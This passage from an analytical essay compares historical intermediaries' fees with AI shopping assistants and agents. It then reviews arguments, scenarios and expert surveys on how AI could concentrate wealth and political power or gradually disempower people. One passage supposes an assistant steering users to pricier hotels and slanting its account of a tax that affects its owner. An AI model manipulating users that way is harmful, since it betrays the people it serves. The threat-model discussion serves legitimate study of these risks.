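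| Intermediary | Could customers go round it? | Could they multi-home? | Who saw the fee? | What did the state do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | Hardly | Yes, but races occur on many exchanges | Almost nobody | Investigated, with no agreed remedy | Profit fell 74 percent in three years |
| App stores | Only partly | Developers could, but few users carry two kinds of phone | Developers | Ordered access to other payment methods and stores | Standard 30 percent rate lasted over a decade |
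| Travel agents | Yes | Yes | Airlines, and later passengers | Left commissions to the airlines | Basic rate fell from 10 percent to zero in seven years |
| Booking systems | Only for direct sales | Airlines used all of them, but each agent usually used one | Airlines | Banned bias and unequal fees | Typical fee rose 31 percent in five years |

The explanation that best fits the results is whether others could bypass the intermediary. Airlines could reach passengers without travel agents, but they could reach a travel agent's business customers only through the system that agent used. High-frequency trading is the exception. Investors could hardly avoid the fast traders, but other traders could copy their methods, and the resulting competition reduced the fast traders' profits without eliminating the cost to investors.

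Multi-homing, or using several competing platforms at once, strengthens sellers' bargaining position only if buyers or their agents do it too. Airlines subscribed to every booking system and developers sold through both main app stores, yet neither gained much bargaining power. They could not credibly threaten to leave a system while travel agents or phone owners used only that one.

Seeing a fee matters less if the person who sees it can't act on it. Developers knew exactly what Apple charged, but Apple stopped them from telling users inside the app where to pay less, and to get the fee lowered they had to persuade Apple or a judge. Airlines set travel agents' commissions themselves, so they could cut a commission by announcing a lower rate. The ability to act on a fee may be as important as any of the four conditions.

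State rules worked slowly and were easy to offset when they covered only one part of the arrangement. Six years after Epic sued Apple, the two companies are still fighting over the fee on linked purchases. A rule can also redesign the market itself. Batch auctions, for example, would remove most of the reward for being a few microseconds faster, but Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms profiting from speed races have a strong incentive to oppose them.

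These comparisons cannot show how often margins last. Each case is well documented because the intermediary became important enough for researchers, courts or governments to study. A payment company that briefly charged 5 percent in 1998 and then lost its customers would probably have left no comparable record, and an intermediary that kept a 1 percent fee for 30 years might also have escaped notice.

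The table has only four rows, so many other explanations would fit the results equally well. A better test would list all the intermediaries that charged substantial fees in one year, such as 1995, and follow each for 20 years. The figures also cover different periods. The travel data end in 2002, when websites had only begun to displace travel agents, and the trading profits cover a slump after a financial crisis.

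### Where AI agents resemble these cases

AI agents could race each other on speed, as high-frequency traders do, especially if shopping assistants keep favouring the first offer they receive, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. A few agent owners might then win most of the deals but keep little of the proceeds.

An assistant that serves households is in a stronger position than a trading firm. It chooses among products that vary in quality, such as hotel rooms, and may have learned its user's preferences over years. A trading firm races to trade identical shares and has no customer whose loyalty it needs. The thin margins of high-frequency traders are therefore better evidence about agents that trade for their owner than about agents that choose for a user.

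App stores are the closer precedent for a default assistant on a phone, partly because Google owns both an app store and an assistant. But an assistant's owner would find it hard to charge the app stores' 30 percent fee on most purchases. A seller of digital items can give up 30 percent and still profit because each extra copy costs almost nothing to supply, while a shoe shop with a 10 percent margin would lose money. Apple takes no commission on physical goods that people buy through apps. Shops can also sell through their own websites, as long as people keep visiting those sites.

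Online shops today are in some ways like the airlines of 1995, because most could still refuse to pay commissions to the makers of AI assistants and lose few sales. But airlines dealt with nearly 24,000 travel agencies, none of them essential, while three companies serve most users of AI assistants. An assistant's maker can also set its own fee, as OpenAI did for Instant Checkout.

In these respects a large assistant is more like a booking system than a travel agency. The comparison is weaker as long as many people use several assistants. If most households came to rely on just one assistant each, shops would have to deal with every large assistant, as airlines had to deal with every booking system.

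## From economic control to political power

A family that owns a thousand times more farmland than its neighbours may still have to sell its wheat at the market price. It has a lot of capital (land, buildings, machines or shares) but no market power. The difference matters for the last two steps in the claim about AI agents, that margins compound into wealth and that wealth becomes power over other people. Some arguments for these steps depend on market power, while others would hold even if competition removed every margin. No country has had an economy that runs mostly on AI, so the evidence consists of scenarios, analogies and forecasts.

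### From an AI workforce to control of institutions

Large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Staff who object to a plan can argue against it, leak it or leave. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could remove this check.

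1. AI replaces much human labour, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital. (Unequal ownership is enough.)
2. A few organisations have far better AI than everyone else. (This needs market power or something close to it, because rivals must be unable to catch up or buy access.)
3. With large AI workforces, a few people can do what once took thousands of willing employees. (Neither. An army could do this without selling anything.)
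4. They use this capacity, and the wealth it brings, to take over institutions or bypass them. (Unequal ownership may be enough to influence a government, but bypassing one would probably take a monopoly.)

The conclusion is that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future.

Hadshar illustrates the steps with an invented company, Apex AI. In the scenario, Apex builds AI in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The American government puts all such work under one council, where Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 Apex's executives can steer every major decision, less because of the company's money than because the other members learn what is happening through systems that Apex controls.

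Assistants could similarly influence the public. An assistant that steers its user towards a more expensive hotel could also describe a proposed tax on its owner unfavourably. The owner would need many users who trust the assistant, but would not need to charge a high fee.

The route through wealth is harder. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and suggests that a similar fraction could one day pay for AI labour. A single supplier might collect trillions, but competing suppliers would have to pass most of the savings from replacing human labour on to their customers. To outgrow the rest of the world, an owner would also have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6 percent of world output.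 The 80,000 Hours profile calls the economic routes it describes "quite speculative".

The second premise has the least support so far, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models and prices have fallen steeply. Hadshar answers that a company could extend its lead by using its AI to develop the next one, as Korinek and Vipra also suggest, but she accepts that this effect may be weak.

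### Governments and firms that no longer need workers

Silicon Valley companies give engineers free meals because the engineers could leave for a competitor. Governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, examines what happens when these reasons disappear.

1. Governments and companies invest in people who earn them money or could remove them from power. (Neither.)
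2. Once AI works better and more cheaply, educating and employing people no longer pays. (Neither. Cheap AI has this effect whoever owns it.)
3. Governments get most of their revenue from AI companies and other owners of capital. (Unequal ownership is enough, since a thousand competing firms can pay tax as well as one can.)
4. People can no longer force governments to share, because AI makes it easier to spot dissent and defeat an uprising. (Neither.)

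Drago and Laine conclude that powerful organisations will stop investing in ordinary people, who will then be unable to support themselves. They rely on market power only to predict that AI labs will collect rents from the whole economy. Losing those rents to competition would not affect the four premises. In an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine says the main worry is society's weaker incentive to care about people, more than inequality between individuals.

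Drago and Laine's evidence is the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens, but the record is mixed. They quote work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in most Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt.

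Norway did better still, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but no oil state shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody's labour. Norway gets only about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes and can strike.

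### Losing influence to competition itself

In the previous two arguments, some people gain power as others lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly everyone could lose power, including the owners.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work and thought. (Neither.)
2. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with faster and cheaper AI. (Neither. This premise needs rivalry, which market power would weaken.)
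3. As that dependence falls, strikes, purchases and votes have less effect. (Neither.)
4. Losses spread from one system to another, for example when companies use their profits to influence laws. (Unequal ownership is enough, though market power would make it worse.)

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to direct its own institutions. They note that workers receive about 60 percent of American national income and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did the work, most of that income would stop going to workers, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want.

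Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people might start with all the income, then see their total income double while the economy grows twentyfold. They live better, but they now receive only a tenth of the income and direct much less of what the economy does. In the absolute case, AI activity also bids up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

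Competition policy could even speed up this process. A company with a comfortable margin can afford to have people check its agents' decisions. If a regulator opens its market to ten rivals, the company may have to drop the checks to match their prices.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out organised opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse, but little that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes or new laws. Past societies did not simply adapt to whatever their inventors produced. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because those who hold back from using AI fall behind those who don't. Both could be right at different times. Opposition has the most force while employers still need workers, so its success depends largely on whether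 people object before they lose that leverage.

### Unequal agents

A tenant who uses a free AI agent to dispute a rent increase may face a landlord who runs a thousand better ones. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three differences between the parties: whether each has an agent at all (availability), how capable it is (quality) and how many each can run (quantity). These differences multiply each other's effects.

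The argument has three premises. First, agents act for their users and compete directly with other people's agents. Second, users differ in the availability, quality and quantity of their agents. Third, better agents get better terms, and larger numbers of agents get more done. Agents can therefore widen existing gaps in wealth and influence. Only the second premise depends on ownership, but unequal wealth alone would make it true, because running ten thousand agents costs far more than running one, even if the supplier sells at cost. Market power would widen these differences between users if the owner of the best model kept it to itself or charged a high price.

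The stronger model got better prices in Anthropic's classified-ads market, which supports the third premise for bargaining. In politics, the number of agents may matter more than their strength. Suppose a council asks residents about a new shopping centre, and an agent can write a distinct, well-argued letter for 20 cents. Five hundred residents send one letter each, while the developer spends $10,000 and sends 50,000. Competition among model suppliers would make the letters cheaper. The council could protect itself by checking identities and counting people instead of letters.

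Sharp and colleagues also describe how agents could reduce inequality. A capable agent could fill in benefit forms for people who now give up on them, or help a small campaign group draft a law. If extra capability stops mattering for most tasks, a cheap agent may be good enough. Sharp and colleagues suggest studying "universal basic agency", a guaranteed minimum of AI help for every citizen. This could close much of the gap in availability and some of the gap in quality, but hardly any of the gap in quantity.

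### How fast a fortune can compound

Suppose an owner has 1 percent of all wealth and reinvests a return of 12 percent a year while total wealth grows 4 percent. Each year the owner's share is multiplied by 1.12/1.04, or about 1.077. After t years it is

share = 1% × (1.12 / 1.04)^t

The share doubles in about 9 years and reaches half of all wealth in about 53. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

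| Case | Yearly growth of the owner's wealth | Share doubles in | Share reaches half in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12% | 9 years | 53 years |
| A tax takes a quarter of the return | 9% | 15 years | 83 years |
| Competition lowers the return to 6% | 6% | 36 years | 205 years |
| The owner pays the same tax and also spends 5% of the fortune each year | 4% | Never | Never |
| The return falls steadily as the share grows, reaching 4% at a share of 20% | 11.6% at first | 10 years | Never |

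The last case is likely for any very large investor, who runs out of good opportunities. A fund with $1 million can put it all into one promising firm, but a fund with a fifth of the world's wealth has to buy a bit of everything.

The starting point also implicitly assumes that everyone else's wealth grows by less than 4 percent a year, because total wealth grows only 4 percent while the owner's part grows 12 percent. Everyone else's wealth would begin to shrink once the owner had a third of all wealth, and people would probably resist long before then. If everyone else's wealth grew 4 percent a year throughout, the owner would need about 62 years to reach half.

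A lasting margin does not by itself produce a 12 percent return. If a gateway earns $1 billion a year forever and investors accept a 4 percent annual return, the gateway is worth $25 billion. Its founder gains that $25 billion once, then earns 4 percent a year on it, like everyone else. To keep increasing their share of wealth, the founder would have to find new gateways, or other investments whose success the market had not already priced in.

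Luck can concentrate wealth without any market power. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) draws on a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which random growth, together with a gap between returns, creates the largest fortunes. Suppose about a thousand investors start with $1 million each, and every year each has an even chance of gaining 40 percent or losing 16 percent. After ten years the typical investor has $2.2 million, while the luckiest one probably has about $29 million.

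### Who would own the capital

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI can do all work. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the income from each one falls and wages rise because workers are scarce. This has limited inequality. If robots can use the hammers, more capital no longer makes workers more valuable, and almost all income eventually goes to capital.

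Capital ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public shares that households hold, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Much of the poorer half's wealth is housing, which may gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel add that some of the best returns are in young private companies, which small investors cannot buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

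Their argument does not depend on a monopoly. They note that the developers of a new technology have rarely kept most of the profits it created. Railways, for example, mainly enriched the people whose goods they carried. Most of the profits from agents might therefore go to the owners of land, energy or factories, and only a modest share to the companies that run the agents.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that income would go almost entirely to capital only under extreme conditions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Investors keep adding machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting:

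return on one more machine > depreciation + reward for waiting

Fast progress makes AI equipment obsolete quickly. If a $100 machine loses $30 of its value in a year and investors want a $3 return on top of that, they will buy another machine only if it earns more than $33 a year, however many machines already exist. At some point another machine may not earn that much, and capital's share of income could then settle at 70 or 80 percent.

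That economy would still be very unequal. If capital received 70 percent of income and the richest tenth owned 75 percent of the capital, that tenth would collect more than half of all income before counting its wages. Albrecht argues well against the endpoint, but large political effects could begin well before the economy reached it.

The critics also disagree about the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a high, progressive and international tax on capital. Albrecht answers that savers can avoid it by saving less. If they insist on a 5 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means an investment has to earn 10 percent, so nobody funds a factory that would earn 7. With fewer machines, the remaining workers produce less and their wages fall. This does serious harm while most people live on wages, but it matters less to someone who no longer earns a wage and would live on the money the tax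 raised.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks both sides are too quick to assume that people, rather than AI systems, will own the capital and that governments will keep enforcing property rights. If people did keep control, he thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone comfortable. In an economy that produced $1 million per person, for instance, a 2 percent tax would pay everyone $20,000 a year. But he doubts that voters with no economic or military importance could collect such a tax.

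### Shareholders, voters, rivals and scarce skills

Many people own shares, directly or through a pension, so they would receive some of the profits from agents. But the poorer half of American households would receive only about 1 percent of the profits that go to household shareholders. A family with $5,000 in shares would have $50,000 if prices rose tenfold, which would help but not replace a salary for long. Small shareholders also have little control, since index fund managers usually vote on their behalf.

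*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the returns from automation will go to someone, that governments can redistribute them, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. The European Commission's order to Meta over WhatsApp shows that officials can still overrule a very rich company, at least temporarily.

Redistribution also becomes affordable if AI makes the economy much larger. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises the pay of workers it complements and lowers the pay of those it can replace, and a transfer from the first group to the second can leave both better off. Suppose an engineer's pay rises from $80,000 to $110,000 while a clerk's falls from $50,000 to $35,000. Restoring the clerk's pay takes 14 percent of the engineer's. If the engineer's pay later rises to $300,000 and the clerk's falls to $20,000, it takes only 10 percent.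 But the tax needed to keep the engineer's income at twice the clerk's rises from 12 to 29 percent. Preventing poverty may therefore get easier while limiting inequality gets harder.

Whether governments will do it is less certain. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges them to tax AI use early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Its comparison with oil states is too sweeping, since it counts Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, even though child deaths in Oman have fallen sharply. Its argument about timing is stronger, because a tax that voters win while employers still need them may survive after they lose that leverage. If they waited until then, they would have to rely on the government's goodwill to get one.

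Capital can also leave for countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Factories run by robots would not need skilled local workers, so a tax haven could attract factories as well as bank accounts.

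Rival owners have good reasons to stop one another from gaining control, and 80,000 Hours lists their resistance among its grounds for optimism. Five comparable AI companies would each have the money and agents to expose a rival's attempt to capture a ministry. But rivalry is a weaker check when the companies share an interest, as they might in lobbying against the same tax.

Competition among owners also protects people better as buyers than as workers. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $4,000 a month, and an agent can do the same work at a cost of $200. If a monopolist charges $3,000 for the agent, the bookkeeper can keep the job by accepting slightly less than that. If ten suppliers compete and the price falls to $200, the bookkeeper would have to accept less than $200. Competition removes the supplier's profit margin and saves employers a great deal, but it leaves the bookkeeper with less bargaining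 power than under the monopoly. Cheaper goods would offset some of the bookkeeper's loss.

Scarce human skills could preserve some of that power. If AI did everything except a few essential jobs, the people who could do those jobs would become very valuable, and Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could then rise. Drago and Laine object that demand for human work also depends on who has money. Parents may prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens may not pay for one, though parents with capital could still hire one themselves. Scarce skills would also protect mainly the people who have them. A few thousand indispensable technicians might stop the economy by striking, but they could settle for better pay for themselves.

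### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the views of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 14 percent. In this scenario, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks. The median forecast for this scenario was that the richest tenth of Americans would hold 75 percent of national wealth in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050. The financial research firm Morningstar puts the current figure at about 71.2 percent.

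If the richest tenth's share of wealth rose from 71.2 to 80 percent by 2050, their wealth would grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, compared with 8 points in the compounding example. Their share was last 80 percent in the United States in 1939, and the country was a democracy then. But the richest tenth includes more than ten million households, so the forecast would be the same whether the gains went to all of them or to five founders.

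The economists also expected much work to remain. In the rapid scenario, they predicted that 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. If they are right, most people will still have some bargaining power in 2050, and the intelligence curse will be at most partial. They were less hopeful about the political response. Nearly 72 percent supported a retraining programme, but the economists gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy. Forty-six percent opposed a tax on computing power.

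In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 risks. They put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

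The definition of a catastrophe was broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert who expected a costly corporate scandal and one who expected a dictatorship could therefore have given the same answer. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. Neither survey gives a probability that the owners of agent fleets or gateways will turn their profits into lasting political power.
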